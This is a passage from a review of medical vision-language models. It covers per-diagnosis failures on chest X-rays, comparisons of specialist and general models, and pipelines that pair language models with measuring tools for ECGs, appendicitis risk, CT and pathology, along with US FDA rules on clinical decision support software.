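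### One average can hide a missed diagnosis

Two models fine-tuned from the same base can differ more from each other than from the base. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, tested five small models on seven chest X-ray findings. For each finding, they used 432 X-rays that showed it and 432 that did not. The table gives the share of true cases that each of four models detected.

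| Finding | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, general | HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | Lingshu-7B | MedGemma 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) | 1.9% | 48.4% | 63.2% | 94.7% |
| Infiltration | 40.0% | 64.1% | 58.6% | 60.4% |
| Fluid around the lung (effusion) | 0% | 0.7% | 70.1% | 78.7% |
| Nodule | 1.2% | 0.2% | 53.9% | 43.3% |
| Air around the lung (pneumothorax) | 0% | 0% | 67.1% | 37.7% |

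HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL reported every pneumothorax as absent, often with a fluent description of healthy lungs, although the condition can be fatal within hours. Lingshu improved on Qwen2.5-VL. According to Kale and Bajwa, Lingshu and HuatuoGPT-Vision both come from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so the difference between them must be due to their training. PathBind lists the older Qwen2-VL as HuatuoGPT-Vision's base, which would make that comparison less exact but would not affect Lingshu's improvement over Qwen2.5-VL.

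High sensitivity can also be misleading. MedGemma had the best overall accuracy, 69.8%, and detected almost every case of atelectasis, but it reported atelectasis in 68% of the X-rays without it. Lingshu was less accurate overall, at 62.0%, but was the only model with balanced accuracy above 59% for every finding.

Kale and Bajwa ruled out several simple explanations for the missed pneumothoraces. Qwen2.5-VL detected none with any of four prompts, and full-resolution images did not help on a sample of 100. A version ten times larger detected only 19 of the 432. The labels are a more serious concern, because they came from written reports and many of the patients already had a chest drain, which a model could detect instead of the disease. In a second dataset, where radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax, Lingshu detected 86.1%, with false alarms in 25.0% of the other X-rays. MedGemma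 detected 47.0%, and the two failing models again detected none.

Lingshu's training seems to have increased the information about pneumothorax in the model's last layer. On the second collection, a linear probe of that layer ranked a random X-ray with a pneumothorax above one without it 72% of the time for Qwen2.5-VL, 75% for HuatuoGPT-Vision and 85% for Lingshu. Qwen2.5-VL, the general model, therefore already had some of the information but did not use it in its answers. Kale and Bajwa suggest that a correction at the output might be enough to repair the failing models. But lowering the threshold for "yes" would not help Qwen2.5-VL much, because on the first collection its score for "yes" relative to "no" ranked the pairs correctly only 59% of the time.

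MedVLM-R1 did worst. It answered "yes" to only 83 of 6,048 questions, although "yes" was the correct answer to half of them, and it produced none of the reasoning that its reinforcement learning was meant to encourage. Its base model was not in the test, so the training may not have caused the bias.

### When specialist models win

*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, a 2024 study cited in *MMBU* (D'Cunha, Lozano and colleagues, 2026), found that medically adapted models did worse than their general versions more often than they did better. The models it tested are now several generations old, and the results of newer comparisons are more varied.

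Whether medical fine-tuning closes the gap depends largely on whether a hospital has its own labelled images. In MedVLMBench, Zhong and colleagues compared 18 general and specialist models on 12 datasets. Positive numbers in the table mean the general models did better, and a difference of 0.01 is one percentage point. Brackets give 95% intervals.

| Comparison | Diagnosis (AUROC) | Image questions (accuracy) |
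|---|---|---|
| Neither model adapted to the task | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.03) | −0.07 (−0.12 to −0.01) |
| General model adapted, specialist not | +0.18 (0.05 to 0.31) | +0.09 (0.03 to 0.14) |
| Both adapted, on unfamiliar kinds of image | +0.05 (−0.01 to 0.11) | +0.06 (0.00 to 0.11) |

Specialists are therefore the better choice for answering image questions without further training, especially when the images resemble those they were trained on. The comparison in the second row is uneven because only the general models had been trained on the task, but it still reflects a real choice between adapting a general model and using a specialist without further training. Adaptation can require a lot of data even when it takes little computing. One of the chest X-ray sets had 223,414 labelled training images. A set of retinal photographs had only 364, and on its 56 test images the adapted general models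 beat the best specialist by just 2 points.

The third row is a fairer comparison because both kinds of model received the same training. On image types that were rare or absent in the specialist models' earlier medical training, that training gave them no advantage and may have been a slight handicap.

#### Whether the test resembles the training data

Developers often train medical models on the training portions of the same public datasets that supply the test questions. D'Cunha and colleagues built MMBU to reduce this overlap. They left out data that medical models commonly train on and assembled questions from 410 other datasets covering 35 types of imaging. They compared six medical models with their general-purpose versions on both the older tests and the matching parts of MMBU.

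All six models improved on the older tests. OctoMed, a medical model that reasons before answering, also improved on MMBU, but MedGemma stayed about the same and the Lingshu models got worse. Familiar test material is a likely explanation for the difference, though the older questions could also be easier to learn for other reasons.

The next table gives F1 scores for multiple-choice classification on MMBU. In the last column, the model had to classify a region that someone had already outlined.

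| Model | Whole image | Outlined region |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.199 | 0.183 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.296 | 0.323 |
| MedGemma 4B | 0.317 | 0.402 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 0.278 | 0.322 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.249 | 0.289 |
| OctoMed-7B | 0.351 | 0.258 |
| Lingshu-7B | 0.150 | 0.170 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.320 | 0.267 |
| Lingshu-32B | 0.333 | 0.311 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.254 | 0.331 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0.157 | 0.250 |

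Lingshu-7B scores below chance, whereas a model that only failed to read the images would score near chance. The scoring counts any answer without a recognisable option as wrong, so the model may have had trouble with the answer format. But a separate chart in the same paper, which compares the models by medical field, puts Lingshu-7B ahead of its general version and Lingshu-32B well behind. The MMBU results for Lingshu are therefore too inconsistent to show whether its training helped.

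#### Task, size, encoder and data

Fine-tuning can help a model with one task and harm it on another. OctoMed-7B gained 10 points on whole images but lost 3 on outlined regions, while MedGemma 4B gained most on outlined regions. Neither could find the region on its own. Every open model, medical or general, scored below chance when choosing the correct box from a list.

The evidence on model size is contradictory. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, Lingshu-7B beat its general version on all seven question sets, by an average of 8 points. The 32B version gained an average of only 2 points and scored lower on two sets. This would make sense if larger general models already contained more medical knowledge. But some overall scores in that paper are higher than both of the partial scores they should average, so the figures may be unreliable. On the Korean examination, only the larger Lingshu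 gained.

A medical encoder does not guarantee better results. MedGemma 4B and MedGemma 1.5 both have one, but only MedGemma 4B beat Gemma 3 at classifying whole images. OctoMed did well with the general Qwen model's encoder design. This fits the linear-probe results, in which general encoders preserved most of the information needed to classify region images.

More training data may help. When D'Cunha and colleagues compared medical models with their general versions, the models with more medical training examples tended to beat their general versions more often, and the amount of data accounted for 41% of the variation. With so few model pairs, a relationship of that strength could easily be chance. None of these studies varied the quality of the data while keeping the rest of the training fixed. For example, PathGen-LLaVA gained far more than Quilt-LLaVA on PathBind, but it had a larger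 base model as well as different training data.

A newer general model may improve results more than medical fine-tuning does. In the main MMBU comparison, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.478 on whole images, ahead of every medical model. In a separate MMBU test with more context in the prompts, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 45.3% across eight tasks, GPT-6 Astra 42.5% and the open Qwen3.8-27B 27.2%. D'Cunha and colleagues included no medical models in that test.

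## Leaving measurement to specialist models and tools

Developers can divide the work among models and tools instead of fine-tuning one model to see, measure and reason. A specialist network or a measuring program extracts findings from the image or signal, and a language model gathers the inputs, combines the findings with the patient's history or explains the result. The ECG tests give a reason to try this, since GPT-5.2 diagnosed well from supplied findings but could seldom extract them itself.

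### One ECG and one table, step by step

Suppose a patient has a heart rate of 70 beats per minute and a PR interval of 220 ms. Software loads the ECG, marks the waves, measures the interval and compares it with the 200 ms threshold. A language model then writes the report.

| Step | Correct output | Possible error | Would anyone notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load the recording | 25 mm per second | The software assumes 50 | Probably. The PR interval halves to 110 ms, but the heart rate doubles to 140, which contradicts the patient's pulse |
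| Mark the waves | P wave starts 220 ms before the QRS complex | The mark is 30 ms late | Only if the report shows the marks on the trace, because 190 ms is a normal value |
| Apply the rule | Prolonged PR interval | Someone has set the limit at 240 ms | Yes, if the report prints the limit |
| Write the report | First-degree heart block | The language model calls the interval normal | Yes, if the report prints the measurement beside the text |

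A VLM that reads the trace directly can make similar errors, but it leaves no reliable intermediate values for a doctor to check.

*Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* describes a system that uses tabular data to estimate a child's risk of appendicitis. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, extracts up to 36 variables from a note about the child. A program checks that the values are plausible, XGBoost calculates the risk, and the language model reports it.

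Suppose the child's white cell count is 12.7 billion per litre, and the program accepts values from 3 to 50. If the language model extracts 127, the program deletes the value and XGBoost runs without a white cell count. If the language model extracts 7.2, the program accepts the value, and probably nobody will notice that the child's count wrongly appears normal.

Units can cause the opposite problem. A sample note in the paper gives "7.7 white blood cells per microliter", a thousandth of the true concentration. The mistake is harmless if the language model copies 7.7 and ignores the unit, but if the model converted the unit as written, the program would delete a result that was originally correct.

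### A trained network against general models

*Physiology-Aware CNN and Zero-Shot Multimodal LLMs for ECG Image Classification* (June 2026) compared how well general models and convolutional networks, which scan an image with small learned filters, label ECG images as normal or abnormal. The researchers trained the networks on 11,896 images from a hospital in Shandong, China, and tested every model on another 1,488, of which 738 were abnormal. The general models received no examples and had to answer with only a label and a confidence score.

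The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall. The general models' scores are for images with a standard ECG grid.

| Model | AUROC | Abnormal ECGs called abnormal | Normal ECGs called abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeadGroupECG, trained network | 0.941 | 88% | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.531 | 83% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.531 | 54% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.522 | 38% | 35% |

GPT-5.2 detected most of the abnormal ECGs only because it called most ECGs abnormal. LeadGroupECG examines groups of leads that face the same part of the heart, but three standard networks without this design scored almost as well, from 0.919 to 0.939. For this task, training on labelled ECGs therefore mattered far more than grouping the leads. The researchers caution that the comparison with GPT-5.2 is not evidence against language models with fine-tuning or tools.

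On 1,685 ECGs from the PTB-XL collection, the trained network's AUROC fell to 0.863 and its false-alarm rate rose to about 34%. The network also doesn't identify the finding behind its classification. Its scores for the groups of leads suggest where the abnormality lies, but not whether it is a long interval or a raised ST segment. A language model explaining the classification would have to guess the reason, so it is better to pair the language model with a program that measures intervals.

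### When a language model extracts and a conventional model decides

The appendicitis study tested whether dividing the work also makes decisions more stable. The researchers trained XGBoost on records of 580 children from Regensburg, Germany, and tested the system on 202 other children from the same hospital and 301 from Düsseldorf. They used a template to turn each table into a note, then had Llama reword it. They also made a reordered version of the notes by swapping the two halves of the template before the rewording.

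Balanced accuracy is calculated from the published counts.

| Hospital and system | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, reordered | Balanced accuracy, original order | Balanced accuracy, reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regensburg, divided system | 85.1% | 80.7% | 86.8% | 83.2% |
| Regensburg, GPT-5.5 alone | 74.8% | 62.4% | 75.5% | 64.4% |
| Düsseldorf, divided system | 80.7% | 76.4% | 66.5% | 58.3% |
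| Düsseldorf, GPT-5.5 alone | 70.8% | 79.7% | 76.0% | 77.0% |

In Regensburg, the divided system was better and more consistent than GPT-5.5. Of the 86 children with appendicitis, it missed two when reading the original notes and none when reading the reordered ones, while GPT-5.5 missed 17 and 19, respectively.

The Düsseldorf results are much less favourable. Of the 301 children, 230 had appendicitis, so diagnosing it in every child would have been 76.4% accurate, the same as the divided system after reordering. The system still missed fewer cases than GPT-5.5 (17 against 41), but it wrongly diagnosed appendicitis in 54 of the 71 children without it, compared with 20 for GPT-5.5. Its result on the original notes is also doubtful, because all four counts match those given in the same paper for LightGBM, a different classifier working directly from the table.

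Reordering raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 9 points in Düsseldorf and lowered it by 12 in Regensburg. The study does not report how many children's diagnoses changed. The rewording may also have caused some of the changes. An audit of 31 Regensburg notes found at least one error in 17 of them, although only 3.4% of the facts checked were wrong.

Passing a table through text lowers the classifier's score. XGBoost scored 89.5% on the original Regensburg table, about 4 points more than with values extracted from the notes and 9 more than with values extracted from the reordered notes. A hospital that already has the table should give it directly to the classifier. All these scores may be optimistic, because the variables include length of stay, which nobody knows when the child first needs a diagnosis.

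The risk scores also need checking. In Regensburg they ranked the children almost perfectly (AUROC 0.982), but the predicted risks differed from the actual frequency of appendicitis by an average of 17 percentage points. A language model that repeated such a risk exactly could therefore still mislead the doctor.

### What measuring tools add on CT scans

*DeepTumorVQA* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of tools at four stages of reading an abdominal CT scan. The stages are recognition (whether a lesion is present), measurement (a size or density), visual reasoning (counting, locating or comparing) and medical reasoning (applying clinical criteria). The test has 10,000 multiple-choice questions about 991 scans.

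Models could call tools to outline an organ, measure it, zoom in on it or look up a medical rule. In the main test, the measurements came from outlines that radiologists had checked. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B.

| Input | Recognition | Measurement | Visual reasoning | Medical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 58.4% | 29.3% | 38.4% | 27.4% |
| Image and tools | 50.1% | 64.8% | 38.0% | 52.3% |
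| Image and tools, no measuring tool | 57.1% | 23.5% | 25.7% | 28.2% |
| Measurements as text, no image | 68.8% | 63.3% | 40.6% | 59.1% |
| Image and tools, 10% measurement noise | 45.9% | 39.6% | 30.9% | 45.5% |
| Image and tools, 50% measurement noise | 46.2% | 22.1% | 31.1% | 47.6% |

Measuring tools more than doubled the measurement score and nearly doubled the medical reasoning score, but they did not help with recognition or visual reasoning. Chen and colleagues conclude that measurement is the main bottleneck. In a fatty liver question, for example, their rule divides the liver's density by the spleen's, and a ratio below 1 indicates fat. If the liver measures 50 units and the spleen 55, the ratio is 0.91. Overestimating the liver value by 10% would raise the ratio to 1.0 and reverse the diagnosis.

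The results with noise complicate this conclusion. Even with 50% noise, the medical reasoning score was 20 points higher than with the image alone, so most of the gain did not depend on accurate numbers. Many patients may be so far from a threshold that a large error does not change the answer, or the tools may have prompted the model to apply the right rule. The test also favours measuring tools, because its creators calculated many of the answers from the same measurements with fixed formulas, and few real diagnoses are made that way.

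The model still got 35% of the measurement questions wrong even when the correct values were available. One cause was repetitive tool use. Two of the models tested with tools reached the eight-step limit on 17–18% of questions. Models also rarely looked up medical rules. Chen and colleagues then trained Meissa-4B, a small medical model, on 20,000 examples of correct tool use. Its accuracy with tools rose from 46.0% to 63.8%, and it almost never reached the step limit. Most of the remaining errors were wrong conclusions from correct measurements.

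The trained model still scored about 61% when the outlines came from automatic software instead of experts. The same model reached 66.3% without tools after fine-tuning on 428,000 questions. Part of that score may come from the answer options, because the wrong numbers fell within 30% on either side of the right one, making the middle options more likely to be correct. Chen and colleagues report that the models ranked in almost the same order when they answered without options.

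### Written criteria and zooming in pathology

A pathologist's findings are harder to reduce to measurements. In *Adaptive diagnostic reasoning framework for pathology with multimodal large language models*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) therefore left the image reading to a general model with fixed weights and improved the written criteria that guide it. The model describes a region image according to the criteria, then makes a diagnosis from both the image and the description. After each round, it reviews its errors on a small labelled set and proposes new criteria. The early rounds keep the criteria with the most varied medical vocabulary, and the later rounds keep the most accurate ones.

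With 30 labelled training images per class, Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy at distinguishing normal breast tissue from invasive cancer rose from 71.9% to 91.3%. With criteria that the researchers compiled from clinical definitions, it reached 86.0%. On a three-class task that included non-invasive cancer, the model's accuracy rose from 60.3% to 77.8%. The open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B improved less on the two-class task, from 55.5% to 67.0%.

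A simple classifier trained on vectors from the general-purpose encoder CLIP scored 92.5% on the two-class task, so the framework's advantage is its readable explanations rather than its accuracy. Three pathologists rated the descriptions, and their feedback raised later ratings by nearly 20%. But the model receives the image again when it makes the diagnosis, so a good description does not prove that the diagnosis depends on it. A useful test would be to change one finding in the description and check whether the diagnosis changes.

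Raiaan and Fahad (2026), in *EVADE*, let a model choose where to zoom. Qwen2.5-VL-7B first answers from the whole image, and the system calculates its confidence as

*c* = λ*c*ᵥ + (1 − λ)*c*ₚ,

where *c*ᵥ is the confidence the model states, *c*ₚ is the average probability it gave to the tokens of its answer, and λ sets the balance between them. If *c* is too low, the model selects a region, software enlarges it, and the model answers again. When the two answers agree and confidence is high enough, the system gives that answer. When they conflict, the model looks at both views together, and the system declines to answer if confidence remains low.

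On three sets of medical questions, including PathVQA, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by up to 45% but hardly improved accuracy. The regions the model selected were more relevant than random or central crops, but it could not use the enlarged view to correct its answers. The benefit came from comparing the two answers and declining doubtful cases. In the CT study, too, enlarging organs without measuring them lowered Meissa-4B's accuracy from 38.2% to 31.5%.

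PathVQA also consists of ready-made images, so enlarging them cannot reveal new detail as zooming into a whole-slide image can.

### Checking the input before reading it

A measuring program will usually return a number even if someone has uploaded the wrong scan. *MedObvious* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether VLMs could catch such mistakes. Each of its 1,880 tasks shows a grid of four or nine images. One image may show the wrong body part, be the wrong type of scan or be upside down, but in 705 tasks nothing is wrong.

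The best of 17 models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reached 63.2% on the study's combined score, compared with 88.4% for human experts. False alarms were the main weakness.

| Reader | Correct when something is wrong | Correct when nothing is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 89.4% | 95.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.1% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 73.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.9% | 2.9% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 44.6% | 64.1% |

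If one in 100 hospital inputs were invalid and Gemini 2.5 Flash performed as it did in this test, then among 1,000 inputs it would catch about seven of the ten invalid ones. It would also raise about 730 false alarms, so staff would soon ignore its warnings.

Question format also affected scores. MedGemma 1.5 scored 86.1% when asked to state the position of the odd image, but 23.6% when asked to choose it from a list. The grids contained scans and endoscopy pictures but no ECGs, and most of the models were small or old, so current models may do better on a real upload. For now, ordinary software is a safer way to get the scan type, body part or sampling rate when the file records it.

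### What dividing the work costs

Specialist tools cover only what their developers planned for. The ECG network cannot identify an arrhythmia, and the appendicitis classifier cannot identify another cause of abdominal pain. A language model could list the diseases the tools do not cover, but it could not reliably detect them itself if it interprets the image poorly.

A language model can also override a correct measurement or draw the wrong conclusion from it. Qwen3.5-9B recognised lesions less accurately when given the image and correct tools than when given only the measurements. Repetitive tool use may explain some of the difference. A simple safeguard is to have the measuring program write its results directly into the report, where the language model cannot change them.

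A hospital has to test the complete system on its own patients, not only each part separately. In Regensburg, the complete system lost accuracy on reordered notes even though XGBoost had not changed. Hospitals also have to repeat the test when they replace the language model or the measuring software, or change the format of their records.

The drawbacks of using specialist tools seem acceptable for ECG intervals and laboratory values, where a program can measure or compare exactly and a doctor can check the result. The case for these tools is weaker for tissue slides, because a specialist network's finding may be as hard to verify as a VLM's diagnosis.

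### Device rules in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device. Its final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), explains which software that supports clinical decisions is exempt. The guidance is not legally binding, but it interprets a law that sets four conditions for exemption. *FDA loosens the reins*, a summary by the law firm McDermott, lists these conditions.

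To be exempt, software must not be intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device or a pattern from a signal recorder. It must display, analyse or print medical information, and support or provide recommendations to a health professional. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

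An FDA presentation on the guidance lists measuring repeated ECG complexes, detecting arrhythmias and measuring structures in an image as functions that fail the first condition. The exemption therefore does not cover a specialist ECG network or a general VLM intended to diagnose from slides. A separate language model that only combines finished findings for a doctor could qualify if it meets all four conditions. It could not qualify if it served patients instead, because its recommendations would not go to a health professional.

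The fourth condition favours systems that show their measurements and rules. A doctor can review a report that includes the PR interval, the marks on the trace and the 200 ms limit, but cannot review the word "abnormal" alone. In a webinar, FDA also said that it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single clinically appropriate recommendation but otherwise meets the conditions, a policy known as enforcement discretion.
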